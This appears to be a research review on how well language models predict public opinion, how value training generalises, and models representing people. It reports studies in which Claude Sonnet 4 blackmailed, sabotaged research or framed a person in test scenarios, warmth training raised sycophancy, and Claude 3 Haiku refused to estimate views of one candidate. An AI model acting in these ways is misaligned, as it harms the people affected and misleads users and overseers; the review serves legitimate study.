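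Kim and Lee's main measure is AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen response in which somebody agreed than to a randomly chosen one in which somebody disagreed. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ordering gets 1. For example, if the system gives scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two people who agreed, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two who disagreed, it orders three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Subtracting 0.2 from all four scores would leave the AUC unchanged but lower the predicted level of agreement by 20 percentage points, so they also checked how close the system came to the share of the public that agreed.

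| What the system had to predict | AUC | Public's answer predicted to within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that individuals skipped | 0.868 | 91.9% of the time |
| Answers in a year without the question | 0.862 | 73.6% |
| Answers to a question missing from the data | 0.701 | 17.5% |

Matrix factorisation, a standard technique that fills gaps using patterns in the answers without reading the questions, did almost as well on the first task, with an AUC of 0.856, but its AUC fell to 0.807 on the second. Reading the question therefore improves predictions only slightly when other people's answers from the same year are available, and more when they aren't.

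On missing questions, only 34.3% of the results fell within even a 10-point margin. The AUC of 0.701 may also overstate how well the system predicts individual people's answers. The two responses in a pair can come from different questions, so a system scores well above 0.5 just by predicting which statements most people agree with. To test how much the respondent matters, Kim and Lee shuffled the respondents' numbers on the second task, so that the system was in effect predicting for the wrong people. Its AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.720. That was still slightly higher than its AUC on missing questions with the right people, though on the second task it had answers from other years.

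### What one year of answers is worth

The drop in accuracy on missing questions has little to do with time. The system's estimates of public agreement were off by an average of 4.6 points for years before a question first appeared in its data, and by 4.9 points for years after it last appeared. The error was only slightly larger for gaps of eight years or more. The survey has answers on whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry only from 2006 onwards, but the system's estimates for earlier years closely followed the rise in support that other pollsters recorded from 1992.

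The system's success on the second task also doesn't depend on a few near-duplicates of the question. Kim and Lee removed the 50 questions whose answers correlated most closely with answers to the target question, and the AUC barely fell.

The system needs somebody's answers to the question itself. When it had answers from only one year, its estimates for other years were off by an average of 5.1 points. When it had none, fewer than a fifth of its estimates were within 5 points. This is consistent with the end-of-life example.

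Claims about predicting answers to "new" questions can refer to either of two cases, which *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) separates. In one, researchers train a model on some surveys and test it on different questions with no further data. In the other, they first train it on a small number of answers to the target question. Only the first resembles the position of a legislator or chatbot facing a question people haven't been asked.

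Even Kim and Lee's third task is easier than predicting answers to questions nobody has asked. The General Social Survey often asks several questions on one theme, so the training data usually includes questions related to the hidden one. Kim and Lee say their result doesn't establish how well the system would predict answers on a topic the survey has never covered, such as attitudes to K-pop.

On the other hand, Alpaca-7B is a small model from 2023, and today's models are far more capable. Size mattered on this task, since RoBERTa-large, an even smaller and older language model, reached an AUC of only 0.573. Kim and Lee also gave the much larger GPT-4o a description of each person and ten of the person's other answers. It predicted 70.3% of the missing answers correctly, compared with 67.2% for their own system. But they chose the ten answers that correlated most strongly with the answer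 to the target question, and researchers normally can't calculate those correlations until people have answered that question. Both figures also need to be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the more popular answer to each question, which would be 67% if majorities averaged 67%.

### Who is harder to predict, and on what

On all three tasks, the system predicted answers better for people with more education and higher incomes than for people with less, better for White respondents than for racial minorities, and better for strong partisans than for independents. The differences were modest. On the second task, the AUC was 0.028 higher for people with a graduate degree than for people who hadn't finished high school.

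Kim and Lee think models predict some groups' answers less well because those groups' opinions are less closely related to one another, so knowing a few of them helps less in predicting the rest. They consider this likelier than the explanation that some groups say less in the internet text language models learn from, since they found a similar pattern with matrix factorisation, which uses no text.

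Questions that many people declined to answer were harder to predict, which fits Converse's account of people with no opinion to report. Questions whose answers followed left-right ideology were easier, but ideology explained only about 5% of the differences in difficulty between questions. The system also predicted answers to many non-political questions well. It should have done much worse on these if it had only placed people on a left-right scale, so this counts against the hypothesis that models learn little more than a general outlook. But these results come mostly from the second task, where the system could learn from other years' answers. It may rely more on outlook when it has only a question's wording.

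### The majority, the spread and the person

Suppose 60% of people favour a policy. A model that predicts "yes" for everyone has the majority right and is right about 60% of individuals, but it has the spread of opinion badly wrong. A second model predicts "yes" for a random 60% of people. It gets both the majority and the spread right, but the share of individuals it gets right is only

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

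So a model can describe the public more accurately while predicting individual people's answers less accurately. Congruence requires only that the model predict the majority's answer. A chatbot that tells users how divided the public is must predict how answers are distributed, and a model acting as one person's delegate must predict that person's answer.

The majority is the easiest of these to predict, as long as it is large. About three-quarters of people who took a side on assisted dying were in favour, so an estimate could be up to 25 points too low and still get the majority right. In March 2025, New York voters preferred scrapping the congestion charge by 40% to 33%, or 55% of those with a preference. Underestimating that share by 6 points would give the wrong majority, and Kim and Lee's system was off by more than 10 points on about two-thirds of its estimates for missing questions.

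In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared two common ways to get a spread of answers from a chatbot. They used GPT-4o mini and 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided people into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, which made 1,680 combinations of question and group. In the usual method, they told the model to answer as a member of the group, 20 times for each combination. In the other, they asked it what percentage of the group would give each answer.

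Asking for percentages worked better than simulating 20 individuals. The percentages gave an average answer closer to the real group's in 73% of combinations, and a closer overall distribution in 77%. The simulated individuals were far too alike, and often all 20 gave the same answer, which helped only when the real group was nearly unanimous. The percentages showed slightly too much disagreement.

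Across all the combinations, the average gap between the predicted and real distributions was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, which on a yes-or-no question means being off by 9 percentage points. Predictions were worst for conservative groups, while gender and race made little difference to the overall fit. Gong and colleagues could also explain about half of the variation in these errors on questions they had set aside, using only the group, the question's wording and the form of the prompt. A developer could use such estimates to decide when a model should abstain and someone should ask people instead. The same approach failed completely for simulated individuals.

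Simulated people are also too consistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) finds that when researchers give a model personas to play, the simulated public is more polarised than the real one, its opinions are more closely linked, and members of the same party differ too little. This is better evidence that models rely on general outlook, at least when playing a persona. Adding random noise to the answers didn't solve the problem, but giving people within a party stable differences from one another helped. In Lauderdale and colleagues' terms, the simulated people lacked idiosyncrasy, and adding instability didn't make up for that. All three surveys were American and political, so models may lean less on party where party matters less.

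The Pew Research Center reached similar conclusions about "digital twins", simulated respondents that each stand in for a real person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), from the same study, adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

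### Simulating a particular person

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes the best-known attempt to predict individuals' answers. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and used the interviews to build an AI agent for each person. The agents then answered questions from the General Social Survey and scored 85%.

The 85% score is adjusted for the fact that people don't always repeat their own answers. Park and colleagues had people retake the survey two weeks later and divided each agent's accuracy by that person's consistency. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, a score of 85% would mean that the agents matched 68% of answers. Agents that knew only people's demographic characteristics scored about 70%, or 56% of answers on the same assumption. Two hours of conversation therefore raised the adjusted score by about 15 points.

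*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) uses a simpler baseline for individual predictions: how often other respondents gave each answer. It requires no information about the person being predicted. This baseline is hard to beat when most people agree, because the most popular answer is then usually right. It can't be calculated for a question nobody was asked.

The survey questions in Park and colleagues' test were also old and well known, so the model's training data may have included a good deal about how different kinds of people answer them. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study in which digital twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they represented. Researchers are nevertheless using simulated people to evaluate policy. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), for example, simulates how adults with different skills would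 judge Canada's national AI strategy.

### Questions newer than the model

When answers to a question already exist, a model may have memorized them. The survey that Gong and colleagues used came out in March 2023, and GPT-4o mini's training text runs to October 2023. Gong and colleagues think the text is unlikely to have included results for each of their 20 groups, but it may have included summaries of the survey. Hiding a survey question during later training, as Kim and Lee did, doesn't remove what the language model has already learned about it.

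Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, avoided this problem by registering their predictions in July 2026, before anyone had answered. The Baltimore Area Survey asks residents of the city and the surrounding county about local life every year. The researchers built a simulated respondent for each of the 1,271 people in the 2025 survey by giving GPT-4.1 the person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. The simulated respondents then answered 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey, and 1,161 real residents later answered the same questions.

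The model predicted fairly well which questions would get high or low average answers. Its predicted ranking correlated with the actual one at 0.71, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for two simple statistical predictions from the 2025 answers. Rankings from random halves of the real respondents correlated at 0.98, so the model still had a lot of room to improve. On a scale from 0 to 1, half of the predicted averages were within about 0.06 of the real ones.

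Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey. Without them, the correlation rose to 0.80, so memory of old results doesn't explain the success.

The model predicted the spread of answers much less accurately. It couldn't reliably identify which questions would divide people most, and its distribution of answers differed detectably from the real one on 20 of the 22 questions. In one case, 85% of simulated residents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones. Only 4% of simulated residents said they knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of real residents. A model that overstates people's knowledge in this way would attribute opinions to many who have none.

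Training the model on answers from earlier surveys made little difference to the ranking of averages, which scored 0.69 or 0.64 depending on the year of the training data, but it improved the ranking of how much people disagreed from 0.31 to about 0.44. Kim and Lee also trained the language model itself on survey answers, on a small scale, with little improvement.

Most of these questions were about everyday life, such as walking, housing and local businesses, and the model ranked questions about behaviour and experience better than questions about attitudes (0.85 against 0.63). It failed to predict which questions would separate conservatives from liberals. The two groups differed so little on these topics that even random halves of the real sample had a correlation of only 0.35 on this measure, but the model's correlation was lower still, at 0.08. The test is therefore strong evidence that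 models can predict answers they have never read, but much weaker evidence about new moral or policy questions.

Fast-moving political opinion seems harder to predict. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examined models' predictions, made during the 2024 presidential campaign, of how voters would view the candidates. All nine model set-ups in the main comparison overestimated how many people viewed Kamala Harris favourably. The median prediction was about 60%, which was 10 to 15 points above the average of five polls, so a flat guess of 50% would have been closer. Internet access didn't reliably help. Errors were smaller for Donald Trump, perhaps because the models had years of polling about him to learn from. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, which had to predict an exit poll of people who voted, while the real polls came earlier and some covered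 all adults. The models also date from 2024 or before.

Verasight, a polling company, reports similar results, though it sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the answer. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, found that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump and within 1.8 on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions it was off by as much as 12.8 points, and bigger models didn't help. Errors are also larger for subgroups than for the whole public. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an early test on familiar political questions in which national figures were within 4 points, while subgroup figures were off by 10 points on average and by up to 30 for the smallest subgroups.

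The November 2026 Senate elections tested models' predictions of something that hadn't happened yet. Across 14 races, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* puts the typical error in the margin between the two parties at 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The synthetic error amounts to about 4 points in each party's share, which isn't bad. But pollsters ask about Senate races constantly, and Morris and colleagues' results suggest that models do best on questions that are asked often. Some researchers now use predictions to supplement fresh surveys, as *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) does.

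### Predicting an answer and giving it

In all these tests, researchers asked a model to predict what people would say or to answer in somebody's place. A user who asks a chatbot whether assisted dying should be legal is asking for the chatbot's own answer. The chatbot may be able to estimate that most people are in favour and still argue against legalisation or decline to take a position. Value training doesn't make a model's own answers follow its estimate of public opinion unless the developer chooses to reward that. Many of Alaska's legislators likewise voted against local views on wolf hunting, even though they could easily look those views up.

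Value training can keep a model from stating a prediction. In the election data, Claude 3 Haiku gave usable estimates of how voters saw Trump but refused to estimate how they saw Harris, on the grounds that it aimed to avoid partisan predictions. Parikh and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately made models cautious about elections. Some developers build models that use predictions to vote or speak for a particular person, but ordinary chatbots don't use predictions this way.

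A model's own answers could also match the public's even if the model predicted the public's answers poorly. A gyroscopic legislator, who follows their own convictions, may vote as their constituents would without ever having seen a poll. If annotators resembled the public closely enough, a model trained on their judgments might match the public in the same way. Tests of prediction would miss this because they don't measure the model's own answers.

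## What do models generalise from the values they are trained on?

A model trained on people's judgments can reliably match their answers to new questions only if it has learned the reasons for those judgments. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and all of these doctors happen to practise family medicine. An AI assistant that sees the choices could conclude that the patient wants explanations, or that the patient wants family doctors. Both conclusions fit the choices, but only the first would help the assistant choose a surgeon for the patient.

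Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Deep Value Benchmark* to introduce an experiment that deliberately creates such coincidences and then breaks them.

### A value or a surface feature

The researchers took 11 moral values, such as justice, tradition and avoiding harm, from two established lists. They paired these with 20 superficial preferences, such as whether an AI system uses formal or informal address. In each trial, a model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user, who always picks the option with the same value and the same surface feature. The other option always has a different value and the opposite feature. The test question then swaps the surface features between the two options.

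In one trial, the user is choosing between AI tools for reviewing contracts:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Choices the model reads (the user always picks the first) | Avoids harm, adapts to the user | Corrects past errors, never adapts |
| Test question | Avoids harm, never adapts | Corrects past errors, adapts to the user |

In the test, a model predicts the first option if it infers that the user cares about avoiding harm, and the second if it infers that the user likes adaptable tools. Random guessing would choose the option that matches the user's value half the time. The nine models, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, chose it in only 30% of about 105,000 answers, ranging from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

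The number of examples made almost no difference. Models given five choices followed the value 31% of the time, and models given 40 did so 30% of the time. We would expect this from the end-of-life example, because another choice that fits both explanations gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Explicitly telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 33%. Asking them to reason before answering lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the surface features. But the models matched values to options accurately when told which values the options embodied, so their difficulty seems to be in working out which value explains a set of choices.

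Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) 42% of the time, but did worst on keeping promises and self-improvement. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, so the 30% figure may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

Following the value may not be the right answer, either. A lawyer might well care more about whether a tool adapts to her than about the other differences between the two tools. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and describe the perfect overlap between value and feature as a worst case. They ran three studies with human participants to check their materials, but none gave people the ambiguous test itself. In one, participants predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time,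 but the researchers had already told them which value the user preferred. Without a human score on the ambiguous test, we can't tell whether people would do better than 30%.

The models also tended to give the same answers as one another. If two models each followed the value 30% of the time, independently, they would agree on

$$0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.58$$

of the questions. On average, pairs of models agreed on 74%. Someone who asks a second chatbot to check the first is therefore getting less of an independent opinion than it might seem.

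The models learned only from examples in the prompt. The researchers did not retrain them, and a model retains nothing from the examples once the exchange ends. The benchmark shows which pattern an already trained model tends to pick up, which is only indirect evidence about what value training does. For direct evidence, researchers have to train a model on a value and see what else changes.

### Training on one value at a time

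In the largest study of this kind, Liu and colleagues trained four open models on single values in 2026. They listed 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work even when false praise is tempting, and keeping quiet about personal opinions on contested political topics. Public preference datasets contained enough relevant comparisons for 49 of the values.

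The researchers trained each model on each of the 49 values in two separate ways: DPO on 4,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer fitted the value better, and fine-tuning on 5,000 artificial conversations that demonstrated the value. They then tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, and had another model score the responses.

To measure how training on value *v*₁ affects value *v*₂, let *a* be the original model's score on *v*₂, from 0 to 1, and let *a*′ be its score after training. The generalisation score is

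$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

If a model's score on *v*₂ rises from 0.6 to 0.8, training has closed half of the gap to 1, so *G* is 0.5. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, it has halved, so *G* is −0.5.

On average, training on a value closed between 26% and 42% of the gap on that value, depending on the model and method, but it also changed the model's scores on other values. For the smaller Qwen model trained with DPO, the average intended effect was 0.33, and the average size of the effect on any other value, up or down, was 0.18. The most extreme side effect was −0.79, which means that training on one value cut the model's score on another by nearly four-fifths.

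Knowing how similar two values' descriptions are barely helps a developer predict whether the values will rise and fall together. Liu and colleagues converted each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checked whether pairs with similar numbers had high generalisation scores. The correlation was 0.05.

Two values from their list suggest how this could happen. One is raising concerns and asking necessary clarifying questions before starting a task. The other is carrying out clear requests without asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The descriptions use many of the same words, but a model that learns to ask more questions may well get worse at the second. And two values whose descriptions have nothing in common may both call for blunter answers.

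Examples of behaviour predicted the effects much better than descriptions did. The best methods used the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. One of the two best averages the difference in activations between responses that follow a value and responses that violate it. Two values count as similar if their average differences point in the same direction. With methods of this kind, the correlation with the generalisation scores rose to 0.45.

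No method based on similarity could have reached a correlation of 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty might affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. Liu and colleagues put the maximum at about 0.89. Squaring the correlations suggests that the best method captured roughly 20% of the variation in rank order, out of a possible 79% or so. Developers can therefore predict some side effects before training, but will still have to find most of them by testing.

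The pattern of side effects was similar across models. Generalisation scores for any two of the four models trained with DPO correlated at 0.89 to 0.93. But when Liu and colleagues compared DPO and demonstration-trained versions of the same model, the correlation was only 0.60 to 0.69. How they taught a value mattered more than which model they taught it to, although the two methods also used different data and starting points. Two companies could therefore adopt the same written principle and end up with models that extend it differently. If they used the same training methods and data, their models might share the same mistakes.

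Real value statements contain many principles, so Liu and colleagues also trained 64 versions of one model, each on a different set of six values. They tested each version by inserting an earlier reply that went against its values and then asking it to continue. Versions trained on values with similar activations were more likely to return to those values, with a correlation of 0.43. For values with similar descriptions, the correlation was 0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance. A value statement can therefore read as coherent without producing a model that returns to its values after going against them.

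### Warmer and more often wrong

Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, even though nothing in the description of warmth suggests getting medical facts wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had replies from real chatbot conversations rewritten in a warmer style that was meant to keep the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked them factual questions. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with increases of 4.9 points on trivia and 8.6 points on medical questions.

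The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question. Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with a false belief.

To check that warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Error rates for these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the original model's to 13 points lower. The researchers suspect that warm language in human writing tends to come with a reluctance to contradict people, so models learned the two together. In the Deep Value Benchmark, models learned a style when they could have learned a value, whereas here training models on a style also changed the substance of their answers.

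Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except in the smallest model. A developer who ran only those tests would have concluded that the warmer model was just as reliable.

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects of training models on each of 15 values, including honesty, humour, privacy and, for comparison, deception and violence. They built a dataset for each value from existing preference data, selecting comparisons in which only one answer expressed the value and marking that answer as preferred. They trained eight open models on these datasets and then also prompted them to express the value.

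Training for any of the 15 values made the models' language more empathetic and more validating. One model trained for humour claimed more often to have a physical body. Training for honesty, empathy or respect for the law made models refuse more harmful requests. Training for creativity made them refuse fewer, and the drop was larger than for deception or violence. This comparison makes deception and violence look less harmful than they are, because models with earlier safety training seldom expressed either value even after the new training. Still, people who preferred a more imaginative poem gave no opinion on whether a chatbot should help with cybercrime.

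These side effects come from training and prompting combined, and in models that already had value training, the chosen value was brought out mostly by the prompt. The labels on the data are also uncertain. Arora's team had a model decide which values each answer expressed. Human annotators agreed with its labels about three-quarters of the time on average, but only 38% of the time for empathy. The team thinks annotators now expect empathy from chatbots and notice it only when there is unusually much of it.

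The two studies also had different results for refusals. Training for warmth left refusals about the same, while training for empathy, a similar value, increased them on the same set of harmful requests. The effect of training a model to be "caring" seems to depend on the examples used, so a developer can't predict it from the value's name.

### What a model knew beforehand

Some of what looks like generalisation from value training may come from the text a model was trained on earlier. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, studied four models that had been trained only to predict text. They gave the models moral claims, for example that it is polite to quit a job with no notice, and used an algorithm to label each claim true or false without any human answers. The algorithm searches for a set of labels in which the model can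 predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other.

For every model, at least 81% of these labels matched those of crowdworkers on a sample of 2,024 everyday judgments. Training on the models' labels worked about as well as training on the human labels. The method did much worse on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant, where one small model improved only from 52% to 60%.

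A model may learn much of everyday morality from internet text before value training begins, and annotators may then be selecting among patterns it has already learned. This could help with questions the annotators were never asked, because the internet covers far more subjects than any preference dataset. A model's answer on a new subject may also reflect the people who wrote that text more than the people whose judgments the developer collected.

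However, the tests are weighted towards questions with an agreed answer. One of the two main datasets left out scenarios on which its annotators disagreed, and both drew on older public material that may have been in the models' training data. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that models learn moral consensus from text, but little about assisted dying.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one scenario, the model misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, so even a superficial detail affected whether the model acted on its training. The researchers think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in the fiction it had seen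 earlier in training.

### Does it help to teach the reasons?

If models learn surface patterns from examples, explaining why the examples are right might help them learn the intended value instead. Anthropic gives reasons in Claude's constitution with a similar hope, and Kutasov and colleagues tested a version of the idea. They mainly measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the wrong action across three scenarios that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

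Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI resists temptation. They then generated new responses to such scenarios in which the AI still resists but also reasons openly about ethics. Finally, they tried conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Wrong action taken |
|---|---|---|
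| None | – | 22% |
| AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists and discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

The drop from 15% to 3% is the most direct evidence that reasons matter, because the AI does the right thing in both sets of examples. The result held when the researchers limited every dataset to 8,000 conversations. But the two sets also differed in other ways. The researchers had instructed the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans in order to get the more reflective responses. They removed these instructions before training, but the responses still reflected them.

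The advice conversations are more relevant to unasked questions because they differ so much from the test. The AI only gives advice to a human facing a dilemma in training, but faces the dilemma itself and can act in the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader set of safety tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios close to the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

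The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing it, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit that part better. Without this step, the model took the wrong action 19% of the time, almost as often as with no extra training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models that recalled the text better also behaved better, so they did more than memorise it. But they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, still did this.

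Midtraining means training on documents of this kind between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), by Li, Wichers and colleagues, applies it to a developer's written specification. According to Liu and colleagues, the method trains the model on artificial documents about a model that follows the specification, so that later training on a single principle generalises to the others.

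A larger experiment, reported in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), had disappointing results. Researchers trained three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well in difficult situations, one on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and one on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

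On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on documents did at least as well as the third, and on most tests it made little difference whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly. On one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on documents about bad behaviour did better. When the models worked as agents, the three versions did not differ significantly overall.

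OpenAI suggests that documents on either kind of behaviour may make the subject more prominent in the model. A similar effect could explain part of the fall in Claude's blackmail rate, since Anthropic's documents also contained a lot of material about how AIs should behave. The two results don't contradict each other, though. OpenAI's documents described fictional incidents, with some explanation of the AI's choice, but did not set out a system of values. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, while Anthropic found that documents and later safety training worked well together.

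OpenAI researchers later had more success by rewarding a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*). The model's behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered. Value training can therefore generalise well beyond its examples. Explanations seem to help, but training on text about good behaviour is not enough by itself.

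### Faithful to the value, wrong about the people

Almost everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't blackmail an engineer, so a model that extends its stated values consistently will give the same answer as the public. The experiments on training with reasons mostly test cases like this, and they score models against a developer's idea of good behaviour. Liu and colleagues likewise score how well a model follows a value, whatever the public thinks of the result.

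On contested questions, a model can apply a value correctly and still misrepresent people who hold it. Suppose a model trained on thousands of answers about refusing treatment has learned that people want patients to decide for themselves, and has ignored every surface feature of those answers. Someone then asks whether assisted dying should be open to people who are severely ill but not dying, and the model's answer is yes, because that is what patient choice implies. A woman who gave the same answers about refusing treatment may say no, even though she still values choice, because she worries that such patients will come to feel they are a burden. Her earlier answers didn't show how much weight she would give this concern, because the earlier questions never raised it.

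Legislators make the same kind of mistake. The Republican in Matsusaka's minimum wage example applies conservative principles consistently and wrongly assumes that the district applies its principles just as consistently. Better generalisation would not correct that assumption.

Generalising the intended values can also make a model represent people less accurately. A perfect score on the Deep Value Benchmark would mean always predicting that people act on their moral values, which would be wrong every time for a user who simply liked adaptable tools. And a model that picked up an accidental leaning in training may agree with the public on a question where its stated values would have led it to disagree. A developer who checked only whether the model had followed its constitution would count that answer as a failure.

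## How do models do when asked to decide on people's behalf?

When a model speaks or votes for someone, its mistake can change the outcome for a whole group, while a bad forecast of a survey answer misinforms whoever reads it. Researchers have tested models that stand in for one person, models that judge what would be good for a person, and models trained on what a public said it wanted. Few of these tests used topics the people concerned had not already discussed.

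### Standing in for one person

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to take over part of a political discussion. Their data came from 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the UK, in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model acting as mediator drafted a statement from the opinions, people wrote criticisms of the draft, and the mediator revised it.

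The trained models wrote only the criticisms. Each received the question, the draft, the person's opinion on the question, and what the same person had written about other questions. The researchers tested the models on people and questions that were not in the training data. Even then, the models always had the person's opinion, so the experiment tests whether a model can defend an opinion it has been given, which is much easier than working out one that nobody has collected.

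Jarrett and colleagues argue that a good representative doesn't need to use the person's words, as long as the discussion ends in a result the person would value as much as the one they would have got by taking part. Their strict formal definition uses the largest possible gap in value under any mediator in a given set and any way of valuing the result. But the experiment used only one mediator and one measure of value, a separate model's estimate of how strongly each person would agree with the final statement.

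By that measure, the trained models caused little or no loss, even when they replaced every criticism in a group. Untrained models caused a significant loss. People's writing about other questions was much more useful to the models than their demographic details.

When the researchers replaced only one person's criticism with a model's, even weak models did fairly well by another measure, in which a larger model compared the final statements. The mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms, so a bad one did little damage. This makes a poor representative look better than it is, and it also means that someone with an unusual objection may have no influence even with a perfect representative. The participants never rated the statements based on the models' criticisms, so their approval of those statements is only a prediction.

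*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) comes closer to the problem of unasked questions. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between random pairs of 67 proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Language models trained on some of these choices then predicted others. They did better than a rule that left-wing volunteers always choose Lula's proposals and right-wing volunteers Bolsonaro's. The models had apparently learned some of the volunteers' individual opinions that ideology doesn't predict. But the proposals came from a presidential campaign, so they were hardly new to public debate.

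*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) asked people how they felt about having a model represent them, which the other two studies did not. An AI agent interviewed each of the 746 participants and then spoke for them in a discussion about how to divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. Participants also tried speaking for themselves in a discussion and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone.

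Most participants preferred to speak for themselves, and they preferred the agents to the single AI. Satisfaction was lowest with the single AI and highest with direct discussion. The agents closed 68% of that gap, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Because each agent had interviewed the person it represented about the topic, this experiment doesn't test unasked questions either.

Anthis and colleagues also ran almost 6,000 discussions with simulated people to see what gave an agent influence. If a person wants to give priority *k* a share *p* of the budget, in per cent, and the group gives it *g*, the similarity between the two budgets is

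$$S = 100 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |p_k - g_k|$$

For example, someone who wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and gets 25 for each priority has a similarity of 80. Similarity was higher when people told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. It also depended on the underlying model. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on any of the other four models, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. Two people can therefore have unequal influence on the decision even if their agents have equally accurate information about their preferences.

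### When the model decides what is good for someone

*From Delegates to Trustees* compares models acting as delegates with models acting as trustees, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a smaller model from each company. The voters were 100 fictional Americans whose biographies GPT-4o had written. The policies covered ten contested topics, such as immigration and pensions, and five where the researchers considered expert opinion settled: vaccination, genetically modified food, free trade, water fluoridation and carbon emissions. Each topic appeared in two opposing versions to guard against wording effects.

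As a delegate, the model predicted the voter's choice from the biography. As a trustee, it scored how good a yes and a no would be for the voter, from 0 to 100, in the short term and the long term. If *w* is the weight on the long term, the value of each option is

$$U = (1-w)\,u_{\text{short}} + w\,u_{\text{long}}$$

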